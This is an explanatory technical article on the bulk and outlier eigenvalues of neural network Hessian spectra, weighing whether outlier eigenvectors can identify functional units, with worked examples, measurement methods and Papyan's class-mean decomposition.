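# Bulk and outliers in neural network Hessian spectra: do they reveal functional units?

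## Loss curvature and the argument for reading functional units from it

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on a set of examples. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and it describes how the loss curves around the current weights. In trained networks, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues lie close to zero in a roughly continuous mass called the bulk. A few much larger eigenvalues, called outliers, are clearly separated from the bulk. A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, often has about as many outliers as classes.

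Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, hope the outliers can reveal functional units as well as the shape of the loss. If the loss is sensitive to only a few directions of change in the weights, those directions might show which parts of the weights carry out which computations. This hope depends on several claims, and one can be true even if the next is false.

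### From the loss to its Hessian

Let θ be the list of all p parameters and L(θ) the loss. The gradient g is the list of p first derivatives, one slope per parameter, and gradient descent trains the network by moving θ in small steps against it. A second derivative gives the rate at which one of these slopes changes as some parameter moves. With p slopes and p parameters, the second derivatives fill a p × p table, the Hessian H. For a small change δ in the parameters, Taylor's formula gives

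L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

An example with two parameters shows what the last term does. The loss L = ½(100a² + b²) is lowest at a = b = 0. Its gradient is (100a, b), and its Hessian has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 from the minimum along a raises the loss by ½ · 100 · 0.01 = 0.5. The same step along b raises it by only 0.005, so the loss forms a narrow valley that is steep along a and almost flat along b.

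An eigenvector of H is a direction v that H only rescales, so that Hv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the scale factor. Here the a axis has eigenvalue 100 and the b axis has eigenvalue 1. The eigenvalue equals the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, so a step of length s from the minimum in that direction raises the loss by ½λs². If λ is zero, the loss is flat in that direction, at least to second order, and if λ is negative, the loss curves downward.

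Eigenvectors need not line up with single parameters. If the valley is rotated by 45 degrees, so that the steep direction changes a and b equally, the Hessian has 50.5 in both diagonal entries and 49.5 in both off-diagonal entries. Varying one parameter at a time would then give a curvature of 50.5 for each, although the eigenvalues are still 100 and 1. In a real network, an outlier direction can be a similar mixture of millions of weights. The top subspace is the span of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where k is usually the number of classes, and the bulk subspace contains every direction orthogonal to it.

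The Hessian also depends on the data. The loss is an average over examples, so the same weights can have different Hessians on different datasets. The quadratic approximation is also accurate only near the weights where it is computed, and how near depends on the stage of training. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found this with a language model of 150 million parameters in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. At every tenth of training, they replaced the true loss with a quadratic and continued training on it. They built the quadratic from the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the loss in the network's raw output scores. From a checkpoint at 90% of training, the quadratic predicted the further fall in loss to within 10% for a stretch equal to 8.4 to 10% of the whole run. From a checkpoint at 10%, it was that accurate for at most 0.3% of the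 run.

### Measuring a spectrum too large to store

An image classifier with 28 million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with 784 trillion entries. At four bytes each, they would take up about three petabytes, so researchers never write out the full matrix. Instead, they use a method from Pearlmutter's *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (1994), which computes the product Hv of the Hessian H and any vector v exactly, with about as much computation as a gradient requires.

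The procedure computes the gradient g, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the result with respect to the parameters. In the example above, with v = (1, 1), the dot product is 100a + b, and its gradient is (100, 1), which is Hv. In an ICLR Blogposts benchmark using JAX, a common software framework, a full Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient.

Multiplying (1, 1) by H twice gives (10,000, 1), which points almost exactly along a. Repeated multiplication turns a vector toward the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and the Lanczos algorithm builds on this. It starts from a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies by H and subtracts from the result any component along the vectors it already has. After m rounds it has an m × m matrix, small enough to compute its eigenvalues directly. Lanczos quadrature treats each of these m eigenvalues as the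 representative of a group of H's eigenvalues, with a weight that estimates the group's share of the spectrum. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, replaced each representative with a narrow bell curve and summed the curves to get a smooth density.

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, checked the method on a digit classifier with 15,910 parameters, for which they could compute every eigenvalue directly. With 90 rounds and ten random starting vectors, the area between the estimated and true densities was about 0.0012, compared with a total area of 1 under each curve.

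The method finds the extremes of the spectrum first and the small eigenvalues last. Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m rounds resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Their own runs went to 1,200 rounds, enough to reach eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest, and the stored vectors filled 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) used ten rounds to measure the spectrum of an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. Ten rounds give ten representative values, which can show roughly how far the spectrum extends but not how many outliers it has.

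Measurement can also create or hide outliers. Rounding errors make Lanczos produce "ghost" eigenvalues, spurious copies of real ones, unless the program stores all its earlier vectors and makes each new one orthogonal to them. Granziol and Juarev approximated each Hessian-vector product by the difference between two gradients at slightly shifted parameters. In a language model with 160 million parameters, they saw isolated outliers for shifts between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

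### Functional units, and why look for them in the weights

A functional unit is a part of the network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation, used on some inputs and not on others. This selective use makes the idea testable. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. They describe two ordinary ways weights can go unused. A weight matrix may respond only to directions absent from the current input's internal signal, or the neuron the weights feed may output zero. They also concede that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

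A "part" here means a vector in the space of all the network's parameters, not a neuron or a layer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output on inputs that call for the fact, but removing the vector from the weights would leave the output on any other input unchanged.

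Most interpretability work starts instead from activations, the intermediate values that a network computes on a given input. The leading method, sparse dictionary learning, rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, object that activations capture the features a network has extracted but reveal little about the mechanisms that extracted them. Because gradient descent acts on the parameters, Braun and colleagues conclude that it is natural to look for the mechanisms there. Some activation-based methods fit simple substitute functions to the network's layers. Bushnaq and colleagues complain that an explanation in terms of these substitutes is hard to turn into a precise edit of the real weights, and just as hard to use for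 predicting what the network will do on unfamiliar data. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adds that learned features can split into several, so sparse dictionary learning yields no canonical list of parts.

Parameter decomposition methods, which this group of researchers developed, look for functional units without using the Hessian. They train a set of weight components to meet four conditions: the components add up to the original weights, as few as possible matter on any one input, those that don't matter on that input can be deleted in any combination without harm, and each is simple. Bushnaq and colleagues have done this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This takes enough compute that *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) proposes looking only for the mechanisms behind a chosen subset of the data. Hessian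 eigenvectors are attractive by comparison because they need no training and follow directly from the weights, the loss and the data.

### The argument in five premises

The sky-is-blue example hints at a link with curvature. When a mechanism is in use, moving the weights along its direction changes the output, and usually the loss too. Strong curvature might therefore identify weights that the network uses, while flat directions might be unused degrees of freedom. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues heuristically that modular networks should have more flat directions than others. A recent code repository, *Hessian Dendrograms*, uses gaps that open in the Hessian spectrum to track how circuits form during training.

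An older use of the Hessian in interpretability is in influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected a particular output. This use does not support reading functional units from the outliers, because influence functions contain the inverse of the Hessian, and *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) notes that inversion suppresses the leading directions.

The most explicit attempt to find units with top eigenvectors is *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, a post from the research training programme SERI MATS. The researchers averaged images of handwritten digits with random block patterns that carried the same label, so that a network could classify the mixture by either cue. A network trained only on mixtures reached about 95% accuracy on them and more than 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone, so it had learned both skills.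 For the main experiment, they used a version with extra pretraining that did well on each cue separately. They computed one Hessian on pure digits and another on pure patterns. To damage one skill, they took a top eigenvector of its Hessian, subtracted the eigenvector's component in the other Hessian's top subspace, and moved the weights along the remainder. The loss was then higher for the targeted skill than for the other.

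The experimenters, however, knew the two skills beforehand and had a separate dataset for each. They report that one cannot simply sort the Hessian eigenvalues of the combined task into two groups, one per skill. The result therefore supports using curvature to steer between known functions, but it supports much more weakly the larger hope of discovering functions nobody has named from one network and one spectrum. That larger hope depends on all five of the following premises.

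1. The outliers are a stable property of trained networks. They should reappear when someone retrains from a different random start, and across architectures, datasets and training methods. Networks that perform equally well without outliers would count against this, as would outliers that vanish under a more careful measurement. Batch normalization, a common layer type that rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch, is a case to watch, since Ghorbani and colleagues found the outliers almost absent in networks that have it.

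2. The outliers arise from what the network computes inside, and not only from labels and the output layer. A ten-class problem has ten output scores and ten groups of labels whatever happens in between, and these alone might produce about ten large eigenvalues. The premise would suffer if a formula that contained only label proportions and output statistics predicted the number, size and direction of the outliers. It would also suffer if two networks that solved a task by different internal algorithms turned out to have matching outliers, or if the eigenvectors lay almost wholly in the last layer.

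3. Learning proceeds along the outlier directions. Papyan cites a 2018 finding by Gur-Ari and colleagues that the gradients in training lie in the span of the top eigenvectors. But a large gradient is not the same thing as progress. In the two-parameter valley, start at a = b = 1 and multiply each gradient by 0.02 to get the step. The gradient points almost entirely along a, yet every step merely throws a from one wall to the other, from 1 to −1 and back, while b shrinks by 2% a time and accounts for the whole fall in loss. The decisive test is to delete the top-subspace part of every update. If the loss falls as fast as before, the premise is wrong.

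4. Each outlier direction corresponds to one unit. Testing this takes a network whose units are known from some other source, such as a toy network that researchers designed around a few separate computations. An eigenvector that blended two of those computations would be evidence against the premise. So would a single computation that was spread over several eigenvectors, or one that lay entirely in the bulk subspace.

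5. Changing the weights along an outlier direction changes one function. Even a direction that matches a unit could fail here, because other units may depend on the same weights. Chrisman and colleagues state a usable standard: the change should strongly affect the relevant samples and have little effect on the rest. Their own directions met it in a toy network that squeezed five features through two hidden dimensions, but those came from loss landscape decomposition, a method that searches for directions with selective effects, and not from the Hessian's eigenvectors. For an outlier direction, the damaging result would be that a step along it harms many unrelated abilities at once. A subtler failure would show up in a control experiment, if a random direction from the bulk subspace, scaled to raise the overall loss by the same amount, turned out to be just as selective.

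## The bulk and the outliers as measured in trained classifiers

The first of the five premises is that outliers are a stable property of trained networks. The best-known early measurements come from networks small enough that every eigenvalue could be computed. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained classifiers with one hidden layer on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With ten hidden units, such a network has 7,960 parameters. After training, almost all eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few large positive ones were separated from the rest. Adding hidden units put more eigenvalues near zero but did not change the large ones.

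One experiment tested what the large eigenvalues depend on by training networks with 18 to 434 parameters to separate two clouds of points in the plane. Each network had two isolated eigenvalues, as did a network trained with squared error instead of the usual classification loss. Widening the clouds so that the two classes overlapped made both eigenvalues grow by more than the random starting weights could explain, judging by about 5,000 repeated runs.

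Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, then varied the number of classes. They drew points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters in 100 dimensions and trained networks with 4,022 to 5,510 parameters to tell the clusters apart. Their plots of the sorted eigenvalues show a visible gap, and the number of eigenvalues above it equals the number of clusters. On MNIST, training with batches of 512 examples produced larger outliers than training with batches of 10, but the same number of them.

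These networks were thousands of times smaller than the image classifiers then in use. In 2018, Papyan repeated the measurement on VGG11, a convolutional image classifier with 28 million parameters, using several datasets. Papyan again found a bulk and outliers, with about ten outliers for ten classes. However, the main plots single out C eigenvalues by construction, where C is the number of classes, because Papyan computed the top C eigenvalues separately and used Lanczos to estimate only the rest of the spectrum. An appendix repeats the plots without this step.

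Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the Hessian spectrum throughout training. Their networks included a ResNet-32, which has shortcut connections between layers, trained on the ten-class photograph dataset CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 trained on the much larger ImageNet. At random initialization, large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum. They vanished within the first 1% of training steps, and after that more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. In the ResNet-32, this means that fewer than 46 of the 460,000 eigenvalues were far from zero.

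The outliers also changed size during training. When Ghorbani and colleagues lowered the learning rate, the large eigenvalues shrank substantially. Removing the shortcut connections shrank all the eigenvalues. A researcher interpreting an outlier's size would therefore have to account for the training schedule and the architecture.

### How many outliers there are

In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) calls his definitions of bulk and outliers somewhat informal. Whether an eigenvalue looks separate from the bulk in a histogram depends on the bin width and the reader's judgment.

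An appendix by Sagun and colleagues shows how much this matters. They counted the outliers in their 2017 cluster experiments with three rules. One cuts the sorted list at the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues, another at the largest ratio, and the third at the "elbow" where the plotted curve flattens. For one series of networks, trained with stochastic gradient descent, the counts were:

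| Clusters | Largest difference | Largest ratio | Elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

In the 19 networks in the appendix, the largest difference gives the exact number of clusters 7 times and the largest ratio never does. The elbow rule does better, giving the exact number for 6 of the 15 networks it covers and missing by one for another 7, but a person has to choose the threshold. So the evidence that there are about as many outliers as classes is stronger than the evidence that there are exactly as many.

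The rules fail partly because the large eigenvalues differ so much in size. If the second is far above the third, the largest difference falls there, however many outliers follow. A spectrum with no real gap could cause the same problem. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, report that the eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow a simple power law. In the power-law sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first few values look isolated in a histogram and the later ones merge into a continuous mass, with no break between them. This makes the boundary between the smallest outlier and the largest bulk eigenvalue partly a matter of convention. But a pure power law would not explain why the number of outliers follows the number of classes up to 50, so the class structure is probably real.

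Reports also differ on whether K classes produce about K outliers or about K − 1, and Ghorbani and colleagues summarize the Sagun results both ways. Softmax, which turns logits (raw output scores) into probabilities, may be one reason for the lower number. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ten logits carry only nine independent pieces of information. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) reports three outliers with squared error and two with softmax in a small model with three outputs. But the two-cloud networks of 2016 had two outliers under both losses, so this explanation does not cover every case.

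Papyan's 2020 paper gives a finer pattern, which accommodates several of these counts. For C classes, a typical spectrum has four parts:

- one eigenvalue far larger than all the others;
- C − 1 further outliers below it;
- C(C − 1), or about C², smaller ones, which may appear as separate spikes or run together into a "mini-bulk";
- the main bulk.

With ten classes, these groups contain 1, 9 and 90 eigenvalues before the main bulk begins. One could defensibly count 1, 10 or 100 outliers, depending on the cutoff. Papyan stresses that the pattern is schematic and that real plots vary. He traces each part of it to a different way of averaging gradients over classes. The group of 90 matters to the search for functional units because a method that keeps only the top C eigenvectors (ten here) discards it.

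### Networks with the outliers suppressed

Networks with batch normalization, a layer that rescales signals using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, are the main exception to the pattern. Ghorbani and colleagues noticed that the outliers lay much further from the bulk in some architectures than in others, and suspected that this layer was the reason. They removed it from networks that had it and added it to networks that did not. The outliers were large without batch normalization and close to the bulk with it in the ResNet-32, a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and the ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

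They then predicted that if batch normalization speeds up training by suppressing outliers, a variant that trains slowly should still have them. To test this, they trained a ResNet-32 that normalized with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset, which was known to make training slow and unstable. Strong outliers appeared. The largest eigenvalue was about the same in both versions, so the versions must have differed in how far the other eigenvalues fell below it.

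Other researchers partially checked the effect of batch normalization in *Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020), which compares spectra 50 steps into the training of a 26-layer WideResNet (a wider version of the ResNet) without shortcut connections. Batch normalization suppressed the outliers there too. So did PreLayerNorm, which does not use batch statistics, suggesting that a wider family of normalizers has this effect.

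It is less certain how completely the outliers disappear. Ghorbani and colleagues track them with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the K-th largest, for K classes. This ratio is large if there are K − 1 outliers, but close to 1 if there are K of similar size, however far they lie from the bulk, and it is uncertain which count is right. The density plots are better evidence, but Ghorbani and colleagues write only that the largest eigenvalue tends to deviate less from the bulk, so it is safer to call the outliers suppressed than absent.

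Even so, the result weakens the first premise. Networks with batch normalization classify images well, and presumably contain whatever mechanisms the task needs. If a change in how a layer rescales its signals can shrink the outliers so much, their prominence is a poor measure of how many mechanisms a network has or how important they are. The top eigenvectors may still keep their meaning, because an eigenvector can keep its direction while its eigenvalue moves closer to the rest. Normalization also changes how the loss depends on the weights, since scaling up the weights before such a layer no longer changes the output. The spectra with and without normalization therefore describe different parametrizations, and the same mechanism could have a different curvature in each.

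### The rank argument for the bulk

The simplest explanation for the many eigenvalues near zero is that a network has more parameters than its training examples can constrain. To make this precise, split the Hessian in two:

H = G + R, with G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ.

G is the Gauss–Newton matrix and n is the number of examples. For the i-th example, Jᵢ contains the first derivatives of the C logits with respect to all p parameters, and Aᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The remainder R contains the second derivatives of each logit with respect to the parameters, weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit.

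Each example can add at most C − 1 independent directions to G, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. G therefore has at most n(C − 1) nonzero eigenvalues, and if p is larger than that, the rest are exactly zero. Sagun and colleagues gave this argument in 2017 for a single output, where at least p − n eigenvalues are zero. For a 28-million-parameter VGG11 trained on 50,000 images in ten classes, G has at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so over 98% of its eigenvalues must be zero.

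This accounts for G but not for R. Sagun and colleagues argued that R becomes negligible late in training, provided the slopes of the loss are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the output. Papyan's 2018 measurements contradict this. He estimated the spectra of G and R separately for a VGG11 trained on MNIST. The outliers appeared in G, at about the same values as in the full Hessian, and R had none. But most of the bulk came from R, which was never negligible compared with G and was sometimes larger. On test data, the eigenvalues of R spread almost symmetrically around zero, and their density fell roughly as their magnitude to the power −2.7. The bulk of a real network therefore includes a continuous spread of small positive and negative eigenvalues as well as many exact zeros.

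The rank argument also fails when data are plentiful. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that the bulk persists when the examples far outnumber the parameters. It persists even for the expected loss, which averages over the whole distribution the examples come from, so the number of examples doesn't limit the rank. Arjevani's explanation starts from nearby, highly symmetric networks. The CIFAR-10 network that Kühn and Rosenow studied also has a large bulk, although the rank argument predicts no zero eigenvalues for it. The network has 410,880 parameters, while 50,000 images with nine independent outputs each allow up to 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues.

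Arjevani also describes how measurements can underestimate curvature. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it has a kink at zero and is straight everywhere else. The average of ReLU(x − w) over normally distributed x has a second derivative of about 0.4 at w = 0, because changing w moves the kink across the data. Software that differentiates each example separately and then averages gives a second derivative of exactly zero, because almost no example sits on the kink. For a ReLU network, the usual measurement need not approach the curvature of the expected loss even with unlimited data.

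### Approximate symmetries

Kühn and Rosenow attribute most of the bulk to changes in one layer that another layer can almost undo. They start with linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar function between layers. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, since M and its inverse cancel. With N hidden units, M has N² entries, so there are N² independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. At a minimum of the loss, each gives the Hessian an eigenvalue of zero.

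The smallest example has 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, for a total of 460 weights. In the linear version, 400 directions are exactly flat and 60 are not, because multiplying the first layer's weights by an invertible 20 × 20 matrix M and the second layer's by M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. A ReLU between the layers acts after M and before M⁻¹, so most of these changes no longer cancel. Only rescaling still does, which means multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

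To see what happens to the other flat directions, Kühn and Rosenow introduced the ReLU gradually. They multiplied negative signals by 1 − ε and raised ε from 0, which gives a linear network, to 1, which gives the full ReLU. The 20 rescaling eigenvalues stayed at zero, while the other 380 rose in proportion to ε² over almost the whole range. The growth is quadratic because a step along a formerly flat direction changes the output by an amount proportional to ε, and the Gauss–Newton matrix multiplies two such changes together. Physicists call such slightly disturbed flat directions pseudo-Goldstone modes.

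The eigenvectors provide the stronger test. For each eigenvector of the ReLU network, Kühn and Rosenow computed an overlap, the squared length of its projection onto the flat directions of the linear network. The overlap ranges from 0, for an eigenvector entirely outside those directions, to 1, for one entirely within them. The bulk eigenvectors had overlaps near 1, but this is weak evidence because 400 of the 460 directions are flat, so even a random vector has an overlap of about 0.87. The high-curvature eigenvectors had overlaps near 0, which is strong evidence. With a second hidden layer, the split remained but was less clean, and the overlap of the leading eigenvectors levelled off at about 0.2.

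They then trained a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and ten outputs. For comparison, they copied its trained weights into a network without the ReLUs. Images add a complication, because some combinations of pixels hardly vary across the dataset, and weights that read those combinations have little effect on the loss. The 100 most variable combinations account for 90% of the variance. In the main experiment, Kühn and Rosenow "whitened" the images, which means that they rescaled these 100 combinations to equal variance and left the rest much smaller. They then treated the rest as constant in the comparison network. Its 410,880 directions divide as follows:

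| Kind of direction in the linear comparison network | Number |
|---|---|
| Not flat (100 input combinations × 9 independent outputs) | 900 |
| Flat because an adjacent layer can undo the change | 32,768 |
| Flat because later layers ignore the change to the first layer | 350,336 |
| Flat because softmax ignores a shift of all logits | 128 |
| Flat only because the input combination hardly varies | 26,748 |

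The third row is by far the largest because the comparison network passes 128 hidden signals to only nine independent outputs. This means 119 combinations of those signals never reach the output, so the weights that feed them can change without affecting it.

In the trained ReLU network, the eigenvectors with the 10th to 900th largest eigenvalues had overlaps close to 0 with the linear network's flat directions, where a random vector would have about 0.998. The top nine eigenvectors lay partly in those directions. Kühn and Rosenow attribute these nine to the average gradient, which ReLU makes nonzero because its outputs are never negative. After the 900th eigenvector, the overlaps rose to nearly 1.

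They could compute only 5,000 eigenvectors, so they also measured how much of the 900-dimensional non-flat subspace those 5,000 cover. The eigenvectors covered about 95% of it for whitened images and 88% for the original ones, whereas 5,000 random directions would cover about 1.2%. The 95% and 88% are easily mistaken for the average overlap of the bulk with the flat directions. The remaining 400,000 or so eigenvectors account for only the uncovered 5% or 12%, so on average they must lie almost entirely in the flat directions.

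On the original images, overlaps changed gradually and the eigenvalues showed no break at the 900th, so the sharp edge is largely due to whitening. The network was also simple, with a test accuracy of 53%. The only convolutional test used a small linear network, and the way it handled the borders of the input broke the symmetry. The study provides good evidence that approximate symmetries account for most of the bulk in fully connected networks, but weaker evidence for the architectures people use on images.

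The most useful finding for the question of functional units is that the network has nine outliers but about 900 directions with substantial curvature. Keeping only the top nine or ten eigenvectors leaves nearly all of those directions in the bulk subspace. The number 900 is the number of well-used input combinations times the number of independent outputs, and calculating it requires no information about the network's internal algorithm.

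### Why "near zero" does not mean "unused"

A direction can have almost no curvature even when the network needs every weight involved. For example, suppose a network has two weights, multiplies its input by a and then by b, and is trained to reproduce the input. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². At the solution a = b = 1, all four entries of the Hessian are 1, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction that raises a and lowers b by the same amount, so this combined change has no effect on the loss to second order. However, setting either weight to zero makes the output zero on every input and raises the loss from 0 to ½.

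Exactly flat directions of this kind are rare in a ReLU network. The CIFAR-10 network has one rescaling for each of its 256 hidden units and 128 shifts of the logits. These 384 directions are less than 0.1% of the total. This helps reconcile Kühn and Rosenow's results with Arjevani's finding that exact symmetries of the loss generally account for only a vanishing share of the zero eigenvalues in the settings he studied. Kühn and Rosenow count the symmetries a network would have without its ReLUs, and when the ReLUs are present, most of these give small eigenvalues instead of exact zeros.

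Moving along a nearly flat direction changes what the network computes, but only slightly. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) distinguishes these directions from exactly flat ones in a theory of deep linear networks. One of its results concerns the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. For a network with d₀ inputs and d_L outputs that learns along r directions, this part has (d₀ − r)(d_L − r) eigenvalues of exactly zero and a separate bulk of r(d₀ + d_L − 2r) nonzero ones. With ten inputs, ten outputs and r = 2, there are 64 zeros and 32 bulk eigenvalues, and a histogram with wide bars could merge them into one peak.

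Rarely used directions have low curvature because the Hessian is an average over examples. Suppose a set of weights stores a fact that matters for one example in 10,000, and the loss on that example has a curvature of 100 along those weights. The average curvature is then 0.01, the same as for a direction with a curvature of 0.01 on every example, so a strong but rare effect and a weak but constant one can have the same eigenvalue. The 26,748 low-variance directions in the CIFAR-10 network are a related case, since the weights involved would matter on images that varied in those ways.

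Weights that a classifier always uses can still have low curvature once the classifier is confident. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between the two logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. An example therefore adds less to the Gauss–Newton matrix as the network fits it better, although the network still needs the same weights to classify it correctly.

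Small eigenvalues can also add up. In a trained ResNet-32 without batch normalization, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues in a small interval around zero contributed almost half of the sum of the absolute values of all the eigenvalues. Analyzing only that network's outliers would therefore leave out about half of its curvature by this measure.

Rarely used directions are especially important here because a functional unit is, by definition, active on some inputs and idle on others. The more specialized a unit is, the smaller its share of the average Hessian, and the more likely it is to lie in the bulk. A second Hessian, computed only on the inputs that need the unit, would help distinguish rarely used directions from those that are flat by exact symmetry. The curvature of a rarely used direction would rise, in the example above from 0.01 to 100, while a direction that is flat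 by symmetry would stay flat. But this requires knowing which inputs need the unit, which is part of what the eigenvectors were supposed to reveal.

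## Class averages of gradients as the source of the outliers

Spare parameters and approximate symmetries explain why most directions are nearly flat, but not why a few curve so strongly. Papyan traced those few to averages of gradients over the examples of each class. The derivation begins with the split of the Hessian into the Gauss–Newton matrix G and a remainder, written below as E instead of R to match Papyan's notation.

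### Where the two parts of the Hessian come from

Let z₁, …, z_C be the logits for one example and ℓ the loss on it. A parameter θₐ affects ℓ only through the logits, so the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂θₐ = Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂θₐ).

When a second parameter θ_b moves, both factors in this sum can change. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

∂²ℓ/∂θₐ∂θ_b = Σₖₗ (∂zₖ/∂θₐ)(∂²ℓ/∂zₖ∂zₗ)(∂zₗ/∂θ_b) + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ)(∂²zₖ/∂θₐ∂θ_b).

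The first term averaged over all examples is G, and the second is E, so H = G + E. If the logits are linear in the parameters, their second derivatives are zero, and so is E. *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) shows that E is also zero in a network with ReLU-like activations if only one layer's weights vary. In such a network, E comes entirely from interactions between layers.

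Now let p be the list of C probabilities that softmax computes from the logits, and let y be the label written as a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the slope of ℓ in the logits is p − y and the matrix of second derivatives is

A = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and ppᵀ has pₖpₗ in row k and column l. The label has dropped out of A. G therefore depends on the labels only through what the network has learned from them.

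Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The rows of A are then (0.21, −0.14, −0.07), (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) and (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09), and each sums to zero. The rows sum to zero for any probabilities, because multiplying A by a vector of ones gives p − p(p₁ + … + p_C) = p − p = 0. A therefore has at least one zero eigenvalue and rank at most C − 1.

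If a step in the parameters changes the logits by v, then the matrix A gives the variance of those changes under the probabilities p, as vᵀAv. A direction therefore has high curvature in G when a step along it pushes apart the logits of classes that each have substantial probability.

The rank limit of C − 1 applies only to a single example. For n examples it rises to n(C − 1), as in the rank argument for the bulk, so softmax alone does not explain why only about C eigenvalues stand out. For so few to stand out, the contributions of different examples must also point in similar directions.

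### Gradients for labels an example does not have

To find those shared directions, Papyan rewrites G in terms of extended gradients. An extended gradient is the gradient an example would produce under a given label, whether or not that label is the true one. For the cat picture, the slope in the logits is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) under its true label, (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) under the label "dog" and (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) under the label "truck". Backpropagating each one to the parameters gives three extended gradients.

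If g_c′ is an example's extended gradient for the label c′, then

G = average over examples of Σ_c′ p_c′ g_c′ g_c′ᵀ.

This holds because A is exactly the covariance of a label drawn at random with probabilities p. In the cat example, the two wrong labels contribute 79% of the sum of A's eigenvalues, although the network gives them only 30% of the probability. The true label contributes little because the network's prediction is close to it, so the gradient for that label is short.

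The formula squares the gradients without first subtracting their mean. This is central to Papyan's explanation in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers…* (2019). For the numbers 9 and 11, the average square is 101, of which 100 comes from the mean and 1 from the spread. Similarly, a group of gradients with a large common mean gives G a large eigenvalue, with an eigenvector close to the direction of that mean.

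Papyan averages the extended gradients in two stages, weighting them by the network's probabilities. He first averages over all examples with the same true class and the same assumed label, for instance all cats under the label "dog". He calls the result a cross-class mean. Averaging the cross-class means for cats over all the wrong labels then gives the class mean for cats. G splits accordingly:

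| Part of G | What it is built from | Directions it can span with ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Between-class | The class means | 10 |
| Cross-class | How each cross-class mean differs from its class mean | 80 |
| Within-class | How single examples differ from their cross-class mean | Limited mainly by the number of examples |
| True-label | Average gradients under the correct labels | 10 |

The cross-class part spans at most 80 directions. Each of the ten classes has nine wrong labels, and a weighted sum of the nine corresponding differences is zero, so each class contributes at most eight independent directions. The true-label part should be small late in training, when the gradients under the correct labels average close to zero.

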